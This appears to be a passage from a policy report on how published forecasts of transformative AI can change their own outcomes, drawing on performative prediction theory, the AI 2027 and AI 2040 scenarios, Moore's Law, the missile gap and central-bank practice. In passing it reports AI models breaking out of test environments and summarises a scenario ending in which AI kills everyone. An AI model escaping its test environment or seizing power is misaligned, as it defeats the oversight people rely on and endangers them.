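Suppose a higher forecast attracts investment, so that if the ministry publishes a probability *p*, the true probability becomes 0.1 + 0.5*p*. If the ministry publishes 40%, the true probability becomes 30%. The consistent forecast is 20%, the solution to *p* = 0.1 + 0.5*p*, because publishing it makes the true probability 20%.

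Now suppose a higher forecast leads governments to restrict AI, so that the true probability becomes 0.4 − 0.5*p*, where *p* is the published forecast. If the ministry publishes 40%, the true probability falls to 20%. The forecast equals the true probability only when *p* = 0.4 − 0.5*p*, so *p* is about 0.27.

A forecaster's error looks smaller than it is in the investment case and larger than it is in the restriction case. In the investment case, a forecast of 40% is 20 points above the consistent one but turns out only 10 points too high, because the response to the forecast makes up half the difference. In the restriction case, the same forecast is 13 points above the consistent one but turns out 20 points too high.

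Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that at least one consistent forecast exists whenever the response is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps. A square graph shows why, with the published probability along the bottom and the true probability up the side, both from 0 to 1. The response is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right, so it must touch the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A forecast is consistent wherever they meet, because the published and true probabilities are equal there. Simon applied the result to election polls, which may draw voters towards the leading candidate or towards the one who is behind.

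The proof shows that a consistent forecast exists, but Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to find it the forecaster has to know the whole response, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved model economy, a correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

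If the response to a forecast changes abruptly at a threshold, there can also be no forecast that stays accurate once published. Suppose a government promises to suspend the training of advanced models if the published probability of early arrival reaches 50%. A forecast of 50% or more would trigger the suspension and lower the true probability to 10%, while any lower forecast would leave it at 60%, so every possible forecast is wrong. The government could avoid this by tightening its rules gradually as the forecast rises, or by tying the suspension to a measured capability, which a forecaster cannot change by publishing a number.

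### When publication selects the outcome

If the true probability responds steeply to the forecast, several forecasts may be consistent. Suppose investors ignore a forecast of early arrival unless it exceeds 30%, so the true probability stays at 10% up to that point. Between 30% and 50%, each extra point in the forecast attracts enough money to raise the true probability by three points. Above 50%, investors have no more money to invest, and the true probability stays at 70%.

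Forecasts of 10%, 40% and 70% are all consistent, but the 40% forecast is unstable. If the ministry publishes 42%, the true probability becomes 46%. If it then corrects its forecast to 46%, the true probability becomes 58%, and after the next correction it reaches 70%. If the ministry starts at 38%, the same process lowers the true probability to 34%, then 22% and finally 10%. A difference of four points in the first forecast, far less than the usual disagreement between experts, determines whether early arrival is likely or unlikely.

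A published forecast can help bring about what it predicts when people copy one another. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, she can publish a correct forecast even if she could not have made one in private, because her announcement determines what everyone will do.

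The ministry cannot use accuracy to choose which of the three forecasts to publish, since all of them would be right. Scoring forecasters on accuracy can even give them a poor reason to choose one. If a tournament scores a forecaster by the square of her error, the average penalty for a consistent forecast is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 at 10% and 0.21 at 70%. She would do best by publishing 10%, whether or not late arrival is better for anyone else. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term steering, as opposed to learning, for improving a forecast's score by moving the world towards an outcome that is easier to predict.

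Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* quotes the researcher Saffron Huang's objection to *AI 2027* that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately is "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". The objection is strongest if the true probability responds this steeply to the published forecast. If the response is shallow, as in the investment and restriction cases, there is only one consistent forecast, and changing the published number moves the true probability by only half as much.

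### Predictions that learn from their own effects

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the question into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a customer will probably default on a loan and therefore charges her more interest, which makes default more likely. As its predictions drift away from the outcomes, the bank retrains its model on newer data, which changes interest rates and defaults again. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining it on the outcomes it helped cause would leave it unchanged.

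Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here *ε* limits how far the data can shift when the model changes, *γ* describes how sharply the measured error curves upwards around the best model, and *β* limits how much a shift in the data can change the slope of that error. If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle.

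For a single published probability and squared errors, *γ*/*β* equals 1. Updating therefore converges if the true probability always moves by less than one point for each point in the forecast. In the table, a forecaster starts at 40% and then repeatedly publishes the true probability that her last forecast produced:

| Forecast | Investment: 0.1 + 0.5*p* | Restriction: 0.4 − 0.5*p* | Strong restriction: 0.9 − 1.5*p* |
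|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Second | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| Fourth | 22.5% | 25% | 22.5% |
| Fifth | 21.3% | 27.5% | 56.3% |
| Consistent forecast | 20% | 26.7% | 36% |

In the last column, 36% is a consistent forecast, but correcting each error produces a larger one. Since a probability cannot fall below zero, the forecasts would end up swinging between 0% and 90%. A forecaster who noticed the swings could make smaller corrections, but she would first have to recognise that her own announcements were causing them.

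A stable prediction can still be a poor one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never contradict them even if another model would have done better. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that forecasts can match outcomes on average even when the response to them jumps, provided the forecaster randomises. In the example of the government that suspends training at 50%, the forecaster would publish 49% about four times in five and 50% the rest of the time. The outcome would then occur about half the time, close to the average forecast. Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass every test of whether they match outcomes on average and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

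This theory fits transformative AI badly because transformative AI arrives only once, whereas a bank can learn from thousands of loans. If the ministry publishes 40% and AI arrives in 2029, nobody can tell whether the true probability was 40% or 80%. Randomising doesn't help, because there are no other occasions to average over. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows how learning algorithms can reach stability without strict limits on the response, but they too learn over repeated rounds.

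The basic theory also assumes that the same forecast always produces the same response. If the ministry publishes 40% in 2026 and again in 2028, the data centres that investors built after the first announcement will still be there at the second. Readers may trust the ministry more or less by then. And a few companies and governments make most of the important decisions, so an election or a change of chief executive could suddenly alter the response. A planner can still use the theory to ask whether publishing a forecast makes the event more or less likely, and roughly by how much, but should not expect to calculate a consistent probability from it.

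### Why a public forecast may get too much weight

Readers respond to one another as well as to the forecast. Suppose a fund manager's own research suggests that transformative AI will arrive in 2040, and a well-known public forecast gives 2028. She considers the two equally reliable, so her best estimate is 2034. But she loses clients if her investments differ too much from those of other managers, and she knows they have all read the public forecast. She therefore has an incentive to plan for a date earlier than 2034.

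Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, worked out how much earlier. In their model, each person wants to be close to the truth and also close to what everyone else does. The weight that each person gives to the public signal is

$$w = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-r)\beta}$$

*α* is the precision of the public signal, *β* is the precision of each person's private information, and *r* is the importance of matching others, from 0 to 1. Precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error. If the manager cares equally about both aims, *r* is 0.5. If the precisions are also equal, *w* is 2/3 instead of 1/2, so she plans for 2032 instead of 2034.

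Everyone in the model acts rationally, but the group does worse than it could. When many people rely on their own research, their errors tend to cancel out, but an error in the public forecast shifts everyone's plans in the same direction. If the true date is 2034, the average manager plans for 2030, whereas an even weighting would have given 2031. Morris and Shin concluded that a more precise public signal can make people worse off, especially when their private information is good.

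Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment on Morris and Shin's paper, argued that their model favours publication except in very special circumstances, and their equations support him. Making a public signal slightly more precise does harm only if the signal's precision is less than one eighth that of private information, meaning its typical error is more than about 2.8 times as large. If the two are equally precise, people are better off with the public signal than without it. Morris, Shin and Tong, in a paper also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, called Svensson's comment an important contribution to the debate over how large the effect is.

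Few ministries have private information about AI that is nearly three times as accurate as the best published forecasts, so under this model they should want those forecasts. Leading AI companies may have such information because they see their own unpublished results. The model also assumes that people's private errors are independent. Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. If so, consulting more of them would add less information than it seems to.

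However, the model leaves out the main worry about AI forecasts, which is that an accurate forecast of early arrival could lead companies to race and take more risks. In the model, people are better off whenever their decisions are closer to the truth, so such a forecast would still count as an improvement.

### Investment, talent and Moore's Law

Sarma and colleagues argue that optimistic forecasts bring in money and talent, which may speed up AI, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. They give no measurements, and the effect is hard to measure because forecasters and investors respond to the same news. For example, the AI Futures Project brought its forecast forward after METR's November report on Anthropic, but an investor who bought more AI shares that week may have read only METR's report.

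Investment usually brings transformative AI sooner, because more computing power allows more research. Lenders paid for much of Anthropic's infrastructure before its sales surged, so expectations can attract large sums. But those lenders needed a forecast of rent and revenue, not a date for transformative AI. An exaggerated forecast could also delay AI if disappointed investors withdrew and left good projects without money.

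A forecast can change what talented people work on. An engineer who expects transformative AI in 2029 may join a leading AI company to take part in it, which would speed it up, or go into safety research or politics to restrain it. Toby Ord's hesitation over writing *The Precipice* shows that beliefs about timing can have this kind of influence, but a few such stories cannot show whether forecasts do more to speed up AI or to restrain it. Researchers could show graduates different forecasts at random and compare the jobs they later applied for, which would at least separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the news.

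Moore's Law is the best-known case of a technological forecast that an industry helped to make true. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the rate to every two years. By the 1990s, according to Sarma and colleagues, the American semiconductor industry was using Moore's Law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. A chipmaker cannot move to smaller components until other firms supply suitable materials, machines and design software. A common schedule let each supplier invest in the next generation with some confidence that the others would be ready. Moore called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knew that a company that didn't keep to that pace would fall behind.

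Nobody knows how fast chips would have improved without the roadmap, since competition alone gave companies good reason to improve them. The forecast also could not remove physical limits. Chipmakers wanted processor clock speeds to keep rising, but heat largely halted that trend in the mid-2000s.

The comparison between Moore's Law and AI works best for inputs such as chips, data centres and power, where suppliers also have to invest years ahead and benefit from a common schedule. It works less well for transformative AI itself, because nobody can list the steps needed to build an AI that doubles the pace of science. The chip roadmaps could list what each supplier had to achieve for the next generation, and the industry could check its progress every year. So although Moore's Law is good evidence that a shared forecast can coordinate an industry, it is only weak evidence that announcing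 transformative AI for 2028 would make it arrive that year.

### Rivalry and the missile gap

Rivalry makes advanced AI arrive earlier if each side believes that the other is close and that coming second would be disastrous. But news that a rival is close can also lead to delay, since some participants in RAND's Two Moonshots exercises responded to it by seeking an understanding with China. Those exercises were role-plays, but Anthropic's actual policy now makes a pause depend on having a significant lead, so a forecast that a rival is only months behind makes a pause less likely.

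The missile gap shows what can happen when such a forecast is wrong. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass-producing missiles. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy and other politicians warned that the United States was falling behind, and Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped bring the estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the United States was actually ahead.

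By then the forecast had helped to justify a larger American programme. Kennedy's administration kept expanding it after learning that there was no gap, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles along with other types. By the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union had about as many intercontinental missiles as the United States. The large Soviet force that American officials had feared did appear, several years late, and the American build-up probably helped to cause it. But the Soviet Union had other motives, including its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Kennedy's decision to keep expanding the programme suggests that American spending had other causes too.

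Several features of the episode also apply to AI. Governments know little about rival programmes, leaders and companies have reasons to boast, and alarming estimates help people who want more money for their own side. A wrong forecast about China's progress could prompt American projects that continue after the forecast is corrected, and could give China a reason to speed up.

Satellites could count missile launchers but can't measure how good an AI model is, so a mistaken belief about a rival might last longer than belief in the missile gap did. AI companies also compete for customers, not just for national advantage. American companies would still race one another if China had no AI programme, which makes it harder to blame the pace of development on any forecast about China. The missile gap began with a large overestimate, whereas forecasts of fast AI progress may be correct. Suppressing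 a correct forecast would leave governments unprepared without stopping the companies.

### Regulation and safety work

A forecast of early arrival can lead governments to restrict AI and so delay it, or to subsidise it and remove rules to win a race. So far there is little sign that forecasts have strongly affected governments in either direction. Even AI milestones have not changed policy dramatically, and a forecast is usually less persuasive than an event. There is better evidence from inside a company. OpenAI paused some work on GPT-6 Astra before it was certain that the model had reached the company's Critical level. But that was a judgement about one existing model over a few weeks, which is far easier to act on than a probability for 2030.

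Some forecasters guard against this feedback by making their forecasts conditional. The AI Futures Project's November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if a government slowed AI down, the dates would not be proved wrong, but nobody could check them either. The condition also doesn't address feedback through investment. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to also estimate how timelines would change under different policies. If a minister hears that the chance of early arrival is 40% without a licensing law and 30% with one, she learns what the law might achieve, which she couldn't learn from the 40% figure alone.

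Safety work may have little effect on the date AI arrives. It could speed up deployment if better safeguards let companies release models they would otherwise hold back, or delay it if testing takes time. Its main purpose is to change what happens when AI arrives. A forecast of disaster can therefore prompt safety work that prevents the disaster, while a forecast of the arrival date still comes true. Cook's spending model describes how a funder should respond to an earlier date, but it is not evidence that funders respond that way.

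The "millennium bug" shows how hard it is to judge a warning after people have acted on it. In the late 1990s, experts warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail in 2000. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. The repairs prevented some failures, but countries that had spent much less also had few problems, so people still disagree about how much of the work was necessary. If governments act on warnings about AI and no disaster follows, people are likely to have the same disagreement.

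The channels can also largely offset each other. Suppose that for every ten points in the published probability of early arrival, investment and rivalry raise the true probability by five points and regulation lowers it by four. The net effect is an increase of one point, so a forecaster who ignored feedback would be only slightly wrong about the date. But the forecast would still have changed the country a great deal, giving it more data centres, more intense rivalry and stricter rules.

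## Publishing several futures instead of one

A forecaster who worries about how readers will respond can describe several futures, so that readers don't all act on the same one. But each reader can then choose the future that suits them. Suppose the ministry publishes three scenarios, in which transformative AI arrives in 2028, 2035 and 2045. A developer who wants to build data centres can cite the first, and a finance minister who wants to postpone spending on auditors can cite the last. The country would then speed up AI while delaying its preparations for it, and might do worse than if everyone had planned for 2035.

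### One path with two endings

The best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), has two endings but only one date for the automation of AI research. It describes month by month how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research in 2027. The story splits when a committee of company and government members votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, AI kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee ends up in control of a superintelligence, and life becomes extremely good in almost every way.

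Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun, in *forecasts vs. fiction* (Sun, 2025), that the work took about five people more than half a year. They ran roughly 25 role-playing exercises and collected comments from over 100 readers. They aimed for accuracy and presented the story as one of many possible futures. Kokotajlo called the chance of events happening exactly as described "extremely small".

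Both endings grow out of the same events up to 2027, so a reader who expected AI to take longer had no ending to turn to. The title also named the year. When the authors published, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* explains the gap with an example. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a stock-market crash, a 30% chance of a war over Taiwan and a 30% chance of serious public unrest, and that any of these would delay AI. Each is less likely than not, so none of them appears in a story made up of the likeliest events. If the three are independent, however, the chance that at least one happens is

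$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 0.66$$

When most possible surprises would cause delay, a story built from the most likely next step at each point will reach milestones earlier than its author's median forecast.

### Who read it and what they did

Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks, and team members gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. The most important known reader was US Vice President JD Vance, who told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in a May 2025 interview that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. According to the transcript in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, Vance answered that he didn't know, because China might not pause too. *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, on the Croatian site tportal, adds that he said he was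 worried about all this.

It is much harder to show that anyone in government acted differently as a result. The *se gyges* post takes Vance's answer as a sign that the scenario had not led him to see a pause as a serious option. But he could have held the same view of China without reading the scenario. Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Vance said the country should be "careful" about AI and told companies to stop if they thought they were building Frankenstein. In the same week he said Americans should not be scared of anything. By then AI models had broken out of their test environments several times, which would have given him reason enough to comment without the scenario.

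In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the United States has built its AI policy, and much of its economy, around the belief that AGI is close. He thinks the White House got many of its ideas from podcasts that promoted the AI 2027 scenario, but he names no decision that would have gone differently without it. The administration also rejected slowing AI development. If the scenario did influence officials, they accepted the race with China but ignored the warning about where that race leads.

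The evidence of an effect on share prices is better, though it comes from another scenario. In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini published a single story set in 2028, in which capable AI agents disrupt the economy and shares fall. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #157* that the story seemed to move the stock market directly, although most shares other than those of credit card companies soon appeared to recover. A few days of movement in share prices does not affect when AI arrives unless it also changes what companies build.

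### Inevitability and fundraising

In her conversation with Reboot, Saffron Huang mainly objects that *AI 2027* makes bad outcomes seem unavoidable. The authors advertised their forecasting records and surrounded the story with charts, which she thinks would convince readers new to the subject that nobody could change the outcome. She also objects to publishing one precise forecast and then pointing to its wide error margins, because by then readers have fixed on the forecast. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found the scenario depressing and discouraging.

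Huang wanted the scenario to show readers where they could intervene. It does include one such point, the committee's vote, but almost no readers will sit on that committee. When she first criticised the scenario online, Kokotajlo answered that policy recommendations would follow and would make more sense once people understood where AI was heading by default. He also preferred a broad public debate to persuading a few powerful people in private. Huang still thought the team could have waited to publish the scenario until the recommendations were ready.

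Research on frightening messages partly supports Huang. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) pooled experiments, mostly on health, with about 27,000 participants. Frightening messages changed people's attitudes and behaviour more when they also told people what they could do about the danger. But the researchers found no conditions in which fear backfired, so the evidence does not suggest that alarming scenarios usually paralyse readers. However, very few people who read about superintelligence can do anything about it as direct as quitting smoking.

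Marcus objects that scenarios like *AI 2027* are "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, which need investors to believe that AGI is imminent. Kokotajlo partly agrees. He told Sun he was worried that companies would use the scenario to raise money and to justify cutting corners on safety, and that this kept him up at night a bit. But he argued that companies would find some other justification if the scenario did not exist. He compared not publishing it to keeping quiet on a bus heading for a cliff in case the driver hits the accelerator.

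That defence assumes that the scenario hardly affects companies but affects the public a great deal. Both can be true if company staff already expected something similar, as Kokotajlo says many did, while most other people had never considered it. Neither he nor Marcus cites an investment that the scenario brought about, so its effect on fundraising is conjecture.

### How the revisions looked from outside

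The team has published several forecasts since April 2025:

| Forecast | What has to happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year, medians somewhat later |
| December 2025 | AI writes software almost autonomously | May 2031 |
| The same | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo), median about 2030 (Lifland) |
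| November 2026 | The same, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |

Journalists often treated 2027 as a firm prediction from the start. The *New York Times* introduced its interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), with the words "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario saying they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive.

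The December forecast then looked like a retreat. The Irish Examiner's headline, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, was typical, and Antena 3 told its Romanian readers that the end would come later. Kokotajlo objected that the team's timelines had always been longer than 2027 and were now slightly longer. In Japan, Isshiki's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* put the delay at about four years, but he was comparing the new model with the old one, while Kokotajlo was describing a change in his own beliefs. Isshiki also told readers that the dates were typical values from a probability model, and suggested using the forecast as a thought experiment about how an organisation should prepare.

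Marcus concluded that AGI was not coming in 2027 and never had been. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry that he had been misled. Toby Ord wrote in his essay for Forethought that most people treat a named year as the date when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

In November 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR's estimates are right, AI is already speeding up AI research by an amount the scenario didn't reach until five months later. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the alarm that followed. Ramez Naam disputes the new forecast in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI does much worse on real research than on benchmarks. He finds that the length of real tasks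 AI can complete at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the scenario implied.

An official who followed only the headlines would have seen the forecast date move from 2027 to 2034 and back to 2027. Much of that swing came from a change of milestone, since the 2034 date was for superintelligence and the latest 2027 date is for an AI researcher. The underlying forecasts also moved, but by less.

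A weather experiment suggests that forecasters should revise their forecasts even though doing so can reduce trust. Jessica Burgeno and Susan Joslyn (2020) had participants decide whether to close schools, using snow forecasts issued two days and one day ahead. Participants trusted the forecasts less when the two disagreed, but inaccuracy damaged trust more than inconsistency did. But snow forecasters learn within a day whether they were right, whereas AI forecasters may wait years. Until then, the public can judge AI forecasters only by how often they change their minds.

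### A recommendation with a later date

Kokotajlo always hoped that other people would write the missing scenarios. One reader wrote a version in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay rapid AI progress until the next decade. But a contest for alternative scenarios attracted only about 15 entries, most of them poor. A publisher that wants its readers to see several futures will probably have to write them itself.

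The team planned two more branches for *AI 2027*, and on 9 July 2026 it published a separate scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). *AI 2040* recommends a course of action, Plan A, instead of predicting one. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Other proposals listed in Axios' *First look* (2026) include forcing AI companies to be more open and spreading power over AI among more companies and countries.

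This partly answers Huang's objection, because the story depends on what governments choose to do. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) describes an informal poll that helps explain the focus on governments. Kokotajlo asked an audience of about 100 people, about 40% of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead the first company to automate its research would be. The typical answer was that it would have a three-month lead and would give up one month of it for safety.

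The new title, "AI 2040", may cause a new misunderstanding, because someone who sees only the title could take it as a forecast that superintelligence is 14 years away. The authors chose the year to show how long a delay they want. Their date for a world without the agreement also soon became outdated, since their November forecast pointed to an earlier date.

Readers can also reject a detailed scenario because of one weak part. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds the economics of *AI 2040* so implausible that he doubts its policy advice as well. That is too harsh on the advice, since a treaty could be a good idea even if the growth figures are wrong. But any publisher who combines a forecast, an economic model and a policy in one story risks the same reaction.

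Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario is deliberately a bit optimistic about governments. He expects that a president will one day panic about AI, and hopes that Plan A will be familiar by then. There is no evidence yet that a government has adopted any of it.

### The climate scientists' quarrel over probabilities

GO-Science gives no probabilities for its five scenarios. Climate scientists argued about the same choice 25 years ago. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to call any more likely than the others. It then used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8 degrees Celsius from 1990 to 2100.

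The climatologist Stephen Schneider complained in *Nature* in 2001 that nobody could judge the danger from such a range. Suppose an official wants to know the chance of warming of more than 4.5 degrees. If she treats every value between 1.4 and 5.8 as equally likely, the chance is 30%. If she assumes that the middle is most likely and that the probability falls steadily to zero at both ends, it is 17%. Schneider wanted experts to estimate the probabilities instead of leaving that to officials. Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper soon did, and calculated a 90% chance that warming would be between 1.7 and 4.9 degrees without new climate policies. But their calculation partly relied on treating the scenarios as equally likely, which the scenarios' writers had never claimed.

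Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, answered that natural scientists can base probabilities on repeated observations, but that future emissions depend on what people decide. They wanted researchers to study the whole range of outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. Their argument is persuasive for scenarios meant to help governments choose. A minister who hears that strict climate policy has a 10% chance of happening may give up on it, even though that chance depends partly on her own decisions.

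The way people used a later set of scenarios supports Schneider's argument. Around 2011, researchers published four new pathways for use in climate models. The highest, RCP8.5, leads to nearly five degrees of warming by 2100. According to Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters (2020), its purpose was to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, and it would require a fivefold increase in coal use. Many researchers and journalists nevertheless called it "business as usual". Hausfather and Peters thought that the policies in force when they wrote would lead to about three degrees.

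This could happen without anyone being dishonest. The other three pathways assumed some action to limit emissions, so RCP8.5 was the obvious choice for a world without any. Its large changes also stand out more clearly from natural variation in a climate model. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues (2020) defended the pathway, arguing that total emissions since 2005 had matched it to within 1% and that it was useful for planning up to the middle of the century. Hausfather and Peters asked researchers to label it an unlikely worst case rather than abandon it.

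A short label might therefore have prevented much of the confusion without settling the argument about exact probabilities. Publishers of AI scenarios can also assign probabilities to time periods instead of stories. The ministry could estimate a 30% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 30% between 2030 and 2040, and 40% later or never, and offer each scenario as one example from its period. The figures add up to 100%, and nobody has to judge how likely a particular story is. This also limits the unpacking effect, because a more detailed story about early arrival would not change the 30%.

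### What central banks have tried

Central banks have long experience of publishing forecasts that people act on. From 1996 the Bank of England showed its inflation forecast as a "fan chart", with shaded bands that indicated probabilities and widened further into the future. In a review for the Bank in April 2024, Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, recommended dropping the fan charts because he thought they had a weak conceptual basis and the public paid them little attention. He wanted the Bank to emphasise its central forecast less and to publish selected alternative scenarios, which could show how it would respond if the forecast proved wrong.

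In May 2025 the Bank of England published two scenarios. In one, weak demand lowered inflation, and in the other, wages and prices kept rising faster than expected. That month, five members of its interest-rate committee voted for a small cut in rates, two for a larger cut and two for no change. The committee might have split the same way without the scenarios, and it is too early to tell whether scenarios help the public more than fan charts did.

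Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, has published a forecast of its own interest rate since 2007 and often adds alternative scenarios. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, it replaced its usual forecast with two scenarios, in which the economy shrank by about 7% or 10% that year. The actual fall was between 2% and 3%. Anyone who took the scenarios as limits would have been badly wrong, so publishing several futures does not ensure that the truth lies between them.

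Investors do not always believe forecasts, even a central bank's forecast of its own decisions. In September 2011, when its interest rate was 2%, the Riksbank published a path on which the rate would rise over the next few years. Investors expected cuts instead, and by the end of 2012 the rate had fallen to 1%. Investors can presumably ignore a think tank's forecast of AI too.

The closest thing to a direct test of whether uncertainty weakens feedback is a laboratory experiment by Ryan Rholes and Luba Petersen (2021). Participants repeatedly forecast inflation in a simulated economy, where their forecasts affected the result. Some saw a single projection from a simulated central bank, and others saw the projection with a band of uncertainty around it. The single projection had more influence on what people expected. The band is therefore a disadvantage for a central bank that wants everyone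 to expect 2% inflation, but an advantage for an AI forecaster who is afraid of setting off a race. The experiment did not test separate scenarios, so it doesn't show what happens when people can choose a favourite.

### Experiments on admitting uncertainty

Officials often fear that people will stop trusting them if they admit uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one experiment on the BBC News website. People read facts about subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming. Some saw a single number, some saw the number with a range, and some read a statement that the number was uncertain. Both the range and the statement made people see the number as less certain. The range reduced trust only slightly or not at all, while the statement reduced it more. The researchers used facts about the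 present and measured trust, not what people did.

Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc (2012) asked participants to decide whether to pay for salting roads before a cold night. Those who learned the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a predicted temperature. The participants had many nights to practise, whereas a government prepares for transformative AI only once.

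Words such as "likely" are a poor substitute for numbers. The IPCC defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%, but David Budescu and colleagues (2014) found that people in 24 countries usually take it to mean a much lower probability. Printing the number beside the phrase brought their interpretations closer to the definition.

Publishing probabilities can also change behaviour in ways the publisher does not want. Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes (2020) showed people election forecasts either as a share of the vote or as a probability of winning. A modest lead in votes can mean a high probability of winning, and people who saw the probability were more confident of the result. In a game where voting cost money, they also voted less. If a ministry announced an 85% chance that AI will not arrive before 2030, people might likewise stop preparing for it to arrive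 sooner.

When a forecast is published as several separate scenarios, readers may give too much weight to one that affects them directly. Lace Padilla and colleagues (2017) showed people maps of possible hurricane tracks and asked how much damage an oil rig would suffer. People expected more damage when one of the lines happened to cross the rig, even though the overall forecast was much the same. Similarly, a hospital manager may be swayed too much by a scenario in which AI disables a hospital, and an energy company may be swayed too much by one in which demand for power collapses.

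### What to decide before publishing

Five choices matter most, and the evidence for them varies a good deal:

| Choice | Advice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scenarios | Publish several, and make them differ in timing as well as outcome | Judgement, from *AI 2027* and the climate pathways. The hurricane experiment warns that readers fix on single paths |
| Named year | Keep it out of the title | One well-documented case |
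| Probabilities | Give numbers for periods, and label extreme scenarios as unlikely | Several experiments, none about AI |
| Points where readers can act | Say who could change the course of events, and how | Pooled experiments, mostly on health |
| Revisions | Date them, and report the same milestone each time | One weather experiment and the headlines about *AI 2027* |

For the ministry, this would mean a short document with a scenario for each period, the probability of that period, and the decisions that could still change what happens. Like the central banks, the ministry can also state what it will do in each scenario, because it controls its own programme, while an independent forecaster can only guess how governments will respond to AI. For example, it could say that it will start the conversion course at once in all three scenarios but open the five-year programme only if early arrival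 begins to look less likely.

That would also make it harder for readers to favour one scenario. A finance minister who prefers the late scenario would find the cost of the conversion course in it, and a developer who cites the early one would find the safety tests that the ministry intends to demand. Nobody has tested whether this works. The ministry could test it cheaply by showing some officials the scenarios alone and others the scenarios with its commitments, then asking both groups how they would spend the same budget.
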